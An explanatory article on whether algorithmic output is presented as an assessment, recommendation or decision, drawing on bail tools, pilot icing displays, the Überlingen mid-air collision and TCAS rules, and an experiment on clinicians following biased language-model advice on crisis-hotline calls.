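# Labeling algorithmic output as a recommendation, an assessment or a decision

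## What the three labels mean and how their effects are measured

Algorithmic decision support is software that computes a result about a person or a situation and passes it to a professional who has to choose what to do. Judges use it when they set bail, doctors when they read scans, banks when they lend, and employers when they sift applications. Institutions can present the same computed result as a description, as advice or as a settled outcome. They tell users which it is with role labels, which are words such as "assessment", "advisory", "guide" or "determination". Regulators, courts and software makers argue over these labels because they seem to affect how closely professionals follow the software, how much authority it acquires, and who takes the blame for a bad outcome.

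### One score, three roles

Suppose a county uses a program that scores everyone under arrest from 1 to 10, with a higher score meaning a greater chance that the person, once released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. Maria scores 6. If the judge's screen shows "moderate risk", the output is an assessment, because it describes a state or a likelihood and names no action. If the screen shows "release", the output is a recommendation, because it names an action that a person may take or refuse. If the program sends a release order straight to the jail and Maria walks out before any judge has looked at her file, the output is a decision, because it determines what happens to her. If a judge instead reads "release" and signs the order, the judge has made the decision and the output is still only a recommendation.

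The European Commission draws nearly the same distinctions in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act. It treats a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value, a recommendation as a suggestion (such as a candidate to hire), and a decision as an outcome that a system produces without human intervention. It adds that recommendations which a system applies automatically "become decisions". An output can therefore change category without any change in its wording.

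Whether an output is an assessment or a recommendation also depends partly on the reader. In *Owning Decisions*, the philosopher Zeiser (2024) imagines software that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous. A doctor who uses the classification as evidence still has to weigh whether to remove the mole, monitor it or leave it alone, while a doctor who reads it as "remove" leaves that choice to the program.

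### Choosing the cut-off

When a score comes with advice, someone added the advice afterwards. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail, the economist Albright (2025) describes a recommendation as the product of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". The mapping is normative because it rests on a judgement about what matters and how much.

Suppose that 1,000 people pass through the invented county's jail in a year, 100 at each score from 1 to 10. If released, 4% of those who score 1 would miss court or be arrested again, and this share rises by four percentage points with each score, reaching 40% at a score of 10. The county now wants the screen to show "release" or "hold". It could put the cut-off at 4 or at 8.

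| | "Release" up to a score of 4 | "Release" up to a score of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| People with advice to release | 400 | 800 |
| Of these, expected to miss court or face a new arrest | 40 | 144 |
| People with advice to hold | 600 | 200 |
| Of these, expected to cause no trouble if released | 420 | 124 |
| Advice for Maria, who scores 6 | Hold | Release |

The higher cut-off would keep 296 harmless people out of jail but lead to 104 more missed court dates and arrests. The program cannot compute whether that is a good trade, but each cut-off implies an answer. At a score of 5, 20 people in 100 would miss a court date or be arrested and 80 would not, so a county that detains them is treating one such failure as at least as bad as four needless detentions. At a score of 8, 32 would fail and 68 would not, so a county that releases them is treating one failure as no worse than about two needless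 detentions.

Medicine has the same problem, and there Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, do the sum for a real tool. ADNEX estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If the estimates are accurate, and if the scan itself costs the patient nothing, the threshold above which surgeons should intervene is

$$t = \frac{\text{harm of an unneeded operation}}{\text{harm of an unneeded operation} + \text{benefit of treating a real cancer}}$$

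Wynants and colleagues put the harm at 5 and the benefit at 80, counted in percentage points of death or severe illness, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. A statistician who minimised the number of misclassified patients would arrive at 31%, having assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a missed cancer and a needless operation are equally bad. With the threshold at 6%, the model detects 98% of the cancers and correctly classifies 61% of the benign tumours. With the threshold at 31%, the same model detects 88% of the cancers and correctly classifies 85% of the benign tumours.

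Assessments also involve value judgements. Zeiser points to developers' choices about what to predict, which data to sample and what standard of fairness to apply. In the invented county, someone chose to count a missed court date the same as a new arrest and chose where "moderate" begins. But "moderate risk", unlike "release", still leaves the judge to work out what should follow from it.

### Four things that tend to change together

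An institution that moves from assessments to recommendations rarely changes one thing at a time. At least four are worth separating.

The role label is the easiest to change. The county could rename its "risk assessment" a "release guide" and leave every screen as it was. It could also keep the old title but replace "moderate risk" with "release", so that the output now names an action. The override rule sets out what a professional must do to depart from the output. A judge might be free to ignore the output, or might have to give a reason or ask a supervisor. The legal effect includes whether the release order takes effect unless a judge objects, whether Maria has a right to contest her score, and whether the vendor needs a regulator's approval before selling the program.

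Staff's formal authority to override an algorithm can differ a lot from what they are able to do in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

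In every case, from cockpit displays to hiring software, it matters which of the four changed. If the county renames its tool, adds the word "release" and starts requiring written reasons at the same time, and releases then go up, no one can tell whether the new name caused the increase.

### Information and cover

One possible reason a label or an added line of advice changes what a professional does is that the professional learns something new from the output. The resulting change in choices is called the information effect. A judge with a few minutes per case may not have taken in Maria's record, and "moderate risk" sums it up. A judge who has never seen her score learns from the advice "release" that it is below the cut-off, but a judge who already knows the score and the cut-off learns nothing more about Maria from that advice.

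That judge may still behave differently because of cover, the protection from blame that a professional gains by following a recommendation that turns out badly. If Maria is back in custody a month later, a judge who released her on advice can point to that advice, while a judge who released her unprompted can point only to her own judgement. The EDPS notes that staff may also avoid overriding an output because they fear what will happen to them if it later proves right. Albright's Kentucky study directly tests cover against information as explanations, in a state that added a recommendation to risk levels judges already had.

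McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, present a theoretical model of a similar idea. The decision-maker treats the algorithm's output as a default that she is reluctant to depart from. The output therefore changes her preferences as well as her beliefs, and she responds to it more than its information warrants. One of their examples is a judge reluctant to overrule a "high-risk assessment", which names no action, at least on its face. Albright similarly reports that a school therapist was uneasy about releasing someone whom a program has marked as high risk. Calling an output an assessment may therefore do little to reduce the pressure on the person who reads it.

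People sometimes follow algorithmic output for reasons unrelated to learning from it or avoiding blame. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. Tiredness or misplaced trust can cause it, even in someone with no reputation at stake. In *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, contrasts this with "aversion bias", the rejection of a system's suggestions on principle, and warns that human intervention can make results worse as well as better.

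Cover concerns the blame that colleagues, voters or the press assign and the legal liability that a court assigns. Felt responsibility is the professional's own sense of having decided. (Philosophers such as Zeiser divide responsibility even more finely.) Blame, liability and felt responsibility don't always occur together. A judge may feel that releasing Maria was entirely her own choice while the newspapers blame the legislature that set the cut-off, or she may feel that she merely processed a form and still be legally answerable. Evidence about one of the three is therefore poor evidence about the other two.

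### Agreement and deference

Adherence is how closely a professional's choices follow the output, whether or not the output is right. Conversely, the override rate is the share of cases in which the professional departs from a recommendation. Both are hard to apply to assessments, because a label such as "moderate risk" doesn't specify an action to follow or reject. Comparing recommendations with assessments therefore requires a measure that applies to both, such as the share of people released at each score.

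Override rates are popular with regulators because computer systems can log them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency among the indicators that an organisation might track. It matters most where an institution relies on having, or claiming to have, a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or makes the choice before an algorithm's output takes effect. If that person never overrides the output, the claim looks doubtful. The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated when someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

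The log records what people chose but not why, so a low override rate could come from a careless reviewer, an accurate tool, a manager who forbids overrides, or a professional who would have chosen the same thing anyway. The EDPS's discussion of the police in Durham, England, doesn't address this ambiguity. From 2017 the force used a program called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk. Officers frequently followed what the EDPS calls the algorithm's "recommendation" (by the Commission's definitions it was a prediction), and the EDPS presents this as a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but showing that would require some idea of what the officers would have done without the program.

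Measuring a recommendation's influence on a judge requires comparing how often the judge's choices match it when the judge has seen it and when the judge has not. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received the output of the Public Safety Assessment in a random subset of cases. The tool produces three risk scores, which a formula combines with factors such as the jurisdiction's tolerance for risk to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge's choice matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw the output and in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not, a difference of 5.6 percentage points.

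Most of the agreement would have occurred without the judge seeing the output. Seeing it added about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Some of the remaining agreement would be expected by chance. Release was so common on both sides that a judge who released the same share of people at random would have matched the unseen recommendation about 57% of the time. The extra agreement did not change the rate at which the judge misclassified defendants. The trial can't show which mechanism produced the 5.6-point increase, because the judge received the scores and the recommendation together.

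Where randomising cases is impractical, researchers can ask each person for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, did this with 46 online participants, who judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. Cases in which the first answer already agrees with the advice are excluded, because they reveal nothing about reliance. Researchers then measure how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. Only giving up a right answer for wrong advice counts as over-reliance. von Felten and colleagues noticed in their data that, after repeated rounds with the program, its tendencies could begin to influence the first answers too, so the baseline was no longer fully unaided. A judge who sees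 a tool's output in half of all cases might well be influenced in the same way.

The EDPS checklist advises organisations to test their staff periodically without the system, which would supply a baseline of this sort from real workplaces. Few published studies have one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, 20 of which used novices. Such experiments can show whether a volunteer sorting invented patients on a web page learns from advice or follows it blindly, but they are poorly suited to detecting cover, because the volunteer has no career to protect.

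## How pilots respond to displays that describe and displays that command

Human-factors researchers, who study how people use machines, were comparing assessments with recommendations by 1990, and some tested working pilots rather than online volunteers. They call an instrument that describes the situation a status display. What they call a command display names an action, but only as a recommendation.

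### Ice on the wing or ice on the tail

Ice makes an aircraft harder to fly, and pilots can't always see where it is. Nadine Sarter, a human-factors researcher then at Ohio State University, and her group surveyed regional airline pilots. Of the 386 who replied, 93% said they relied mainly on looking for ice, which doesn't help much in detecting it on the tailplane at night. Pilots need to know where the ice is because wing and tailplane stalls require conflicting responses. If the wing stalls (loses lift because air no longer flows smoothly over it), the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot generally has to pull it up and reverse the last change of flaps.

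Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two displays meant to help pilots deal with icing, using a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. The displays were right 70% of the time.

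Both aided groups did better than the pilots without an aid when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that pilots in the study stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% of the time with an aid that gave accurate information, and 89% of the time with one that gave inaccurate information. They don't break these figures down by display, but Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information harmed performance especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

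Taken at face value, the figures mean that this aid did more harm than good. At 70% accuracy, aided pilots would stall about 39% of the time (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), compared with 30% for unaided pilots. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided stall rate. Even that figure assumes that pilots would react to each error in the same way if errors were rarer, but pilots who rarely see an aid make a mistake may well check it less.

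A description could also leave pilots worse off than no aid at all, because the ice could be in only two places and each had its own remedy, so "tailplane" came close to naming the response. Zeiser's doctor who reads "potentially cancerous" as "remove" is in much the same position. The status display still left the pilot one step in which to notice that the aircraft wasn't behaving as if it had ice on its tail. A pilot who sees only the recommended response has to work back to the diagnosis before she can check it.

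Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display where a pilot has to react at once, for example to a stall, even if the action will sometimes be wrong. They suggest a status display where a wrong action would have very severe consequences or where the pilot has more time. These criteria conflict for an approach in icing conditions, because a stall close to the ground is urgent and a wrong response to it can kill everyone on board.

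With only nine pilots in a group, one unusually trusting pilot accounts for a ninth of the group's data, and having each pilot fly 20 approaches doesn't make up for that. The difference between accurate and inaccurate information is the more reliable finding, because the same pilots experienced both. The comparison between the two displays involves different pilots and different content, since one group learned where the ice was and the other learned what to do. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a designer changed only the role label. Like the experiments with online volunteers, it also can't show much about cover.

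### Earlier and later experiments

Crocoll and Coury (1990) had already found a similar pattern in a simulated air-defence task, in which participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some participants saw the aid's identification of each aircraft, some saw its advice on whether to engage, and some saw both. Wrong output harmed performance less among participants who saw only the identification.

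Onnasch and colleagues included both experiments among the 18 in their 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the aids in each experiment by "degree of automation", meaning how much of the work the machine did, from only gathering information to also analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. They then calculated the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between the degree of automation and people's performance. While the automation worked, people tended to perform better with more of it (an average correlation of 0.51). When it broke down and they had to do the task by hand, they tended to perform worse if they had been using more automation (an average of −0.34, from nine experiments).

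The contrast was sharpest in six experiments that compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also selected an action, where the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that automation is most likely to cause trouble when it moves from analysing information to selecting an action, which is roughly the difference between an assessment and a recommendation.

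The −0.90 is less solid than it looks. According to the meta-analysis's table, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and neither was the icing study or the air-defence study. A breakdown also differs from wrong advice. An operator whose aid has stopped working has to manage without it, while Sarter and Schroeder's pilots had an aid that was still running but gave them wrong advice. The meta-analysis is good evidence that people cope worse with losing an aid that did more for them, but it only indirectly supports the claim that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong assessment.

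All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in a reasonably complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not only in degree, and that researchers should develop principles from the complex settings themselves. Accident investigations are one way to do this, although each covers a single case.

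### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, usually called TCAS (ACAS in official rules), which tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders. When two aircraft get dangerously close, the system first issues a traffic advisory, an assessment that the crew hear as "traffic, traffic". They look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre in response to this advisory alone. If the danger persists, the system issues a resolution advisory (RA), which names an action, such as "climb, climb". The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The rules use the label "advisory" for both the assessment and the instruction.

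On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots on board was flying from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers and nine crew was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. Their paths crossed at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, in airspace that controllers in Zurich managed. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

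| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller starts instructing the crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | RA to descend; the crew start to comply within about two seconds | RA to climb; at the same moment, the pilot starts the descent that the controller wants |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
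| 21:35:10 | RA to descend faster; the crew comply | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew report a "TCAS descent" to the controller | |
| 21:35:24 | | RA to climb faster; the aircraft keeps descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Eight seconds before they collided, both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in altitude. All 71 people on the two planes died.

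The Tupolev's crew had noticed the RA. The captain, in the left seat, was flying under the supervision of an instructor, who sat on the right and was in command. A copilot with no official role on the flight sat behind them. Three seconds after the RA, the copilot said that the system was commanding a climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The captain then pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped steepening. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, the instructor acknowledged it, and the captain pushed the column forward again. When the system commanded a faster climb, the copilot spoke up again.

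The controller didn't know that either crew had received an RA. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it sounded and 13 seconds before the collision. They couldn't report it earlier because the radio channel was busy. The controller had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was ahead and to the left.

### What the rules said about which to obey

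The documents in force that night from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide standards for flying, did not give one answer. According to the BFU, ICAO's operating procedures described the system's indications as information to "assist" pilots and preserved the pilots' "best judgement and full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. In an attachment to a different set of standards, ICAO warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an RA. Neither passage covered what pilots should do when a controller asked them to manoeuvre against an RA.

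ICAO had answered the question in its training guidance. In a letter to member states, ICAO quotes training objectives from August 1997 for pilots who receive conflicting instructions from a controller and the system: "the pilot should follow the RA". Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities repeated the sentence in a 1998 leaflet for airlines. But training guidance carries less force than an operating procedure, and an airline could leave it out of its own manual.

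The manuals of the two operators differed. The Boeing's manual required its crew to start the manoeuvre immediately and never to fly in the opposite direction to an RA. They could disregard one only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and it was absolutely clear that they didn't need to change course. The Tupolev's manual contained two passages that its crew could not both obey at 21:34:56. One described keeping a lookout and carrying out all of the controller's instructions correctly as "the most important tool" for avoiding collisions, with TCAS as "an additional instrument". The other prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to the system's advice.

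A Russian national rule may have made descending seem even more natural. It required a pilot on a collision course to descend if he noticed the other aircraft on his left, and the Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. But in the exchange about whether to climb or descend, the instructor mentioned only the controller.

The documents also differed on who bore responsibility. In a circular of October 2001, the US aviation regulator advised that a crew who don't respond to an RA have effectively taken "responsibility for achieving safe operation". An American crew therefore had more protection from blame if they followed the system than if they followed the controller. The Tupolev's crew, whose manual put the controller's instructions first, might reasonably have expected the reverse, but nothing in the recorded exchange suggests that they were thinking about blame.

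### How much the word "advisory" explains

The word "advisory" may not explain why the Tupolev's crew disregarded the system. The manufacturer published its pilots' guide in Russian as well as English, and the guide stated that pilots must follow an RA unless they invoke emergency authority. This casts doubt on a claim made by a contributor to a pilots' forum discussion, *Ueberlingen collision final report*, that Americans understood the "advisory" to be a command but the understanding was lost when others translated the manuals. The contributor also claims that the US regulator chose the word to limit the liability of the software's American developer, but offers no document in support, so this claim is unverified.

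The system's instructions were called advisories in both cockpits, and the Boeing's crew began to comply within two seconds. The words the crews heard from the loudspeaker were "climb" and "descend", which are commands in ordinary English, not "advisory". If the label had an effect, it must have come earlier, when pilots learned how much authority the system had.

This isn't a fair test of the label, because only the Tupolev's crew had a controller telling them to do the opposite. A near-collision over Japan on 31 January 2001 is a closer match. James Albright, a pilot, describes the circumstances as nearly identical in his account of the Überlingen accident, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012). Two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people received proper RAs, and a trainee controller gave one of them a conflicting instruction. The pilots saw each other and, by Albright's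 figure, missed by 35 feet. This makes it harder to attribute Überlingen to one crew or one country's manuals.

The order of events also mattered. The controller's instruction reached the Tupolev seven seconds before the RA, and the instructor had already told the captain to descend while the controller was still speaking. Obeying the RA, which was to climb, meant reversing a manoeuvre the crew had just started, and none of them had ever had to obey the system in an emergency. If the RA had come first, they might have acted differently, even with the same rules and the same label.

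Their training gave them little practice for that moment. The four crew members who had trained on TCAS had passed a course with a practical session aboard a parked aircraft, but their airline had no simulator with the system installed. The Boeing's crew had practised responding to RAs in a simulator, and its captain had done so again the week before. The difficulty was not confined to one airline. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, notes in *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* that several operational problems during the system's introduction had been attributed to poor crew training.

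One controller was working while his colleague rested, an arrangement the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated on quiet nights for years. He noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. If he had noticed it earlier, the crew would probably never have had to choose. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the company accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

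The BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late intervention and the Tupolev crew's descent against the RA. Its systemic causes were the company's night staffing and the poor integration of TCAS into aviation, including rules that were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". It did not list the word "advisory" as a separate problem. A firmer name might have helped persuade the instructor that the system took priority over the controller, but his manual would still have given conflicting guidance. A clear rule about which to follow would have resolved the conflict under either name.

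### A stricter rule under the same name

Regulators have a reason to be strict about collision avoidance that they don't have with icing. A pilot's independent judgement is a check on an icing aid, but a pilot who acts independently of TCAS can make the other crew's RA wrong. "Descend" was good advice for the Boeing only as long as the Tupolev didn't descend too, and the Boeing's crew had no way of knowing what the Tupolev's crew would do. Crews also have very little time. The collision came 36 seconds after the first RA, and the system's designers assume that pilots will respond to an initial RA within five seconds.

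The BFU therefore held that the system's design allows only one procedure after an RA. In a passage that FlightGlobal quotes, the investigators called TCAS "semi-automatic" and said this procedure "is to follow the generated RA". They accepted that a crew might have to depart from a controller's instructions to do so.

In 2003, ICAO amended its operating procedures to state explicitly that pilots must immediately follow a resolution advisory (RA) as indicated, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. In a bulletin that October, EUROCONTROL (2003), the European air traffic management organisation, told pilots that the amendment made clear the need to follow an RA.

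The new text also addresses a common reason for departing from an RA, which is that the crew can see the other aircraft and judge that they are safe. Before the accident, both the Boeing operator's manual and the published German procedures let crews disregard an RA on those grounds. In the amended procedures, ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the RA, and that visual impressions can mislead, particularly at night. The Tupolev's crew had been looking for the Boeing in the dark after the controller gave them the wrong direction, and the navigator had said that it would pass beneath them.

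ICAO tightened the rule on overriding a resolution advisory (RA) but kept the label "advisory". Pilots may refuse an RA only when following it would endanger the aircraft, which leaves them much less freedom than the label suggests. The RA still isn't a decision, because someone has to fly the manoeuvre, but it is no longer advice in the everyday sense. European law is equally strict. According to *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, an aviation-safety reference article, the operating rule requires crews to act in the direction of the RA even when this conflicts with the vertical part of a controller's instruction.

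ACAS X, a successor to the system's original software, cut the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% in simulations. ICAO still uses the term "resolution advisories" in its proposal for ACAS X and envisages no change to the operating procedures.

ICAO made other changes in 2003 besides amending the procedures. On 13 March, its Council adopted an amendment to a separate set of standards, applicable from 27 November, that requires airlines' operations manuals to include instructions, procedures and training requirements for using the system. Alongside the amended procedures, ICAO also published new guidance on training pilots. If pilots followed RAs more faithfully after 2003, the rule, the manuals and the training could each have contributed, but the label could not, because it stayed the same. This is about the closest the aviation record comes to separating the effect of a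 label from the effect of the rules around it, and it shows only that regulators can impose a near-mandatory duty without changing the name.

### When the controller stops being responsible

A pilot who leaves an assigned height because of an RA also changes who is responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Under the ICAO rules in force in July 2002, which the BFU reproduces, the controller stopped being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre as soon as it left its clearance to comply with the RA. When the pilot later reported the manoeuvre, the controller had to stop trying to change the aircraft's path, though he could still pass on information about other traffic.

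This meant a controller could lose responsibility without knowing it. The Boeing left its assigned height about two seconds after its RA, and its crew reported this roughly 20 seconds later. In between, the controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. Under the wording of the rule, he was by then no longer responsible for separating the two aircraft, but he had no way of knowing that, and nothing had triggered his duty to stop giving instructions.

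*ACAS Regulation and Procedures* quotes a later version, in which the controller's responsibility ends when the aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with an RA "or a pilot reports an RA". A report is now enough to transfer responsibility, even if the aircraft hasn't yet left its clearance. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Under the 2002 rules, the controller resumed responsibility only after acknowledging that the aircraft had returned to its clearance, or after the crew acknowledged a new clearance while returning to the old one.

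The later wording still leaves a gap if the pilots manoeuvre first and are too busy to speak, or if someone else is using the channel. When ICAO amended the procedures in 2003, it listed automatic transmission of RAs to controllers on the ground as a possible remedy for further study.

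## Clinicians given a flag, a summary or an instruction

The two displays in the icing experiment differed in content as well as form. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, came closer to changing only the form. They showed clinicians a language model's output either as a recommendation or as a flag. For some clinicians, they also biased the model to see how much of the bias would carry over into the clinicians' choices.

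### The crisis-hotline experiment

Each participant read summaries of eight calls to an invented crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, the participant had to either send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The wrong choice is dangerous in either case, because a violent man may hurt the medics and a man who isn't violent may come to harm if the police arrive.

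Adam and colleagues randomised the man's race and religion. The man in a given call was white for some participants and African-American for others, and the call either described him as Muslim or did not mention religion. The participants were 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts recruited through social media and university email lists. They answered online between May and December 2021.

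One group, of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts, worked without a model. The other four groups saw output from either an unbiased or a biased language model. The unbiased model suggested calling the police equally often whatever the man's race or religion, while the biased one suggested it much more often if he was African-American or Muslim. Adam and colleagues made the biased model by training GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on just 2,000 extra sentences.

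Two of these groups read recommendations, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other two saw flags, worded "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model selected medical help, the recommendation groups were advised to send it, while the flag groups saw no flag. Each participant saw only one kind of model and one kind of message.

### What the flag changed

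Adam and colleagues measured adherence with an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a clinician who calls the police 40% of the time has odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The odds ratio is the odds of calling the police when the output favoured it, divided by the odds when the output favoured medical help. A ratio of 1 means the output made no difference.

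Suppose a clinician calls the police 40% of the time when the model favours medical help (an invented figure). With an odds ratio of 2.82, her odds of calling the police would rise from 0.67 to 1.88 when the model favours the police, so she would call them 65% of the time. With an odds ratio of 0.87, she would call them 37% of the time. The table gives the odds ratios Adam and colleagues found, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

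| What participants saw | Clinicians | Odds ratio | Non-experts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, biased model | 90 | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 103 | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) |
| Flag, biased model | 79 | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 97 | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 87 | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 114 | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 80 | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 94 | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |

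Clinicians who read recommendations followed the biased model about as closely as the unbiased one. Clinicians who saw flags followed the unbiased model to some extent but did not detectably follow the biased one. Non-experts ignored the flags from both models.

Adam and colleagues also calculated the odds of a police call for an African-American man relative to a white man, and for a Muslim man relative to a man whose religion the summary didn't mention. A ratio above 1 means more police calls for the minority group.

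| | No model | Unbiased, recommendation | Unbiased, flag | Biased, recommendation | Biased, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differ from 1 by more than chance would readily explain. People who showed no bias when they worked alone acquired one from the recommendations, and clinical experience didn't protect them. (Adam and colleagues caution that the summaries stated race and religion outright. A name or an accent might have brought out biases that these summaries didn't.)

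The evidence that flags prevented the disparity is stronger for religion than for race. Finding a significant disparity in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, so the two ratios need to be compared directly. For clinicians, the published figures imply that the ratio for Muslim men was about 1.9 times as high with biased recommendations as with biased flags, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.3. For African-American men it was about 1.4 times as high, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.4, which is compatible with no difference.

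Adam and colleagues conclude that flags leave clinicians enough leeway to use their own judgement. But the model's bias could affect clinicians' choices only if its output influenced them, and the adherence figures show no detectable influence from the biased model's flags, so those clinicians would have done about as well without the model.

### How much of the difference is wording

In the calls where the model favoured police involvement, the flag and the recommendation gave participants nearly the same information. The instructions had already linked violence to calling the police, so participants who believed the flag knew to call them. Neither extra information nor protection from blame, which online volunteers don't need, can easily explain why the recommendation had more influence.

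When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation groups saw advice to send it, while the flag groups simply saw no flag. The odds ratio therefore compares advice to call the police with advice against it in the recommendation groups, and a warning with no warning in the flag groups. Part of the 2.74 for clinicians with the unbiased model could come from advice that steered them away from the police, which the flag groups did not receive.

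That could account for nearly all of the gap between 2.74 and 1.57. If the two recommendations had equal and opposite effects on the odds, each would contribute a factor of about 1.66, the square root of 2.74. If clinicians took a flag exactly as seriously as a recommendation and treated the absence of a flag as neutral, the flag's odds ratio would also be 1.66, and the actual ratio was 1.57. The same reasoning doesn't explain the result for the biased model's flag, because the square root of 2.82 is 1.68, which is well above the whole confidence interval around 0.87.

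But withholding a model's output may itself influence clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat severely breathless patients drawn from real hospital records. A model scored each patient's likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease from 0 to 100. Every clinician handled three cases without the model and then six with it. A randomly chosen half saw every score, right or wrong. For the other half, the researchers hid the wrong scores and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

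Clinicians in that second half had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but they still behaved as though it did. For conditions where the model was wrong or deferred, clinicians working alone failed to treat 31% of the patients who needed treatment, compared with 42% when the model deferred. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the visible scores drew their attention to other conditions.

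If clinicians read something into an explicit statement that the model had no opinion, those in the hotline experiment may well have read a missing flag as "not dangerous". The missing flag would then have partly served as advice to "send medical help", and wording would explain more of the gap than the square-root calculation suggests. Repeating the experiment with "our model found a low risk of violence" in place of the missing flag would settle this.

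Jabbour and colleagues' results are also evidence that descriptions can do harm. Their model's scores were assessments, and wrong scores reduced treatment accuracy from 62% to 50%. Each condition had one standard treatment, such as antibiotics for pneumonia, so clinicians could infer the action almost directly from the score, as the pilots could from "tailplane".

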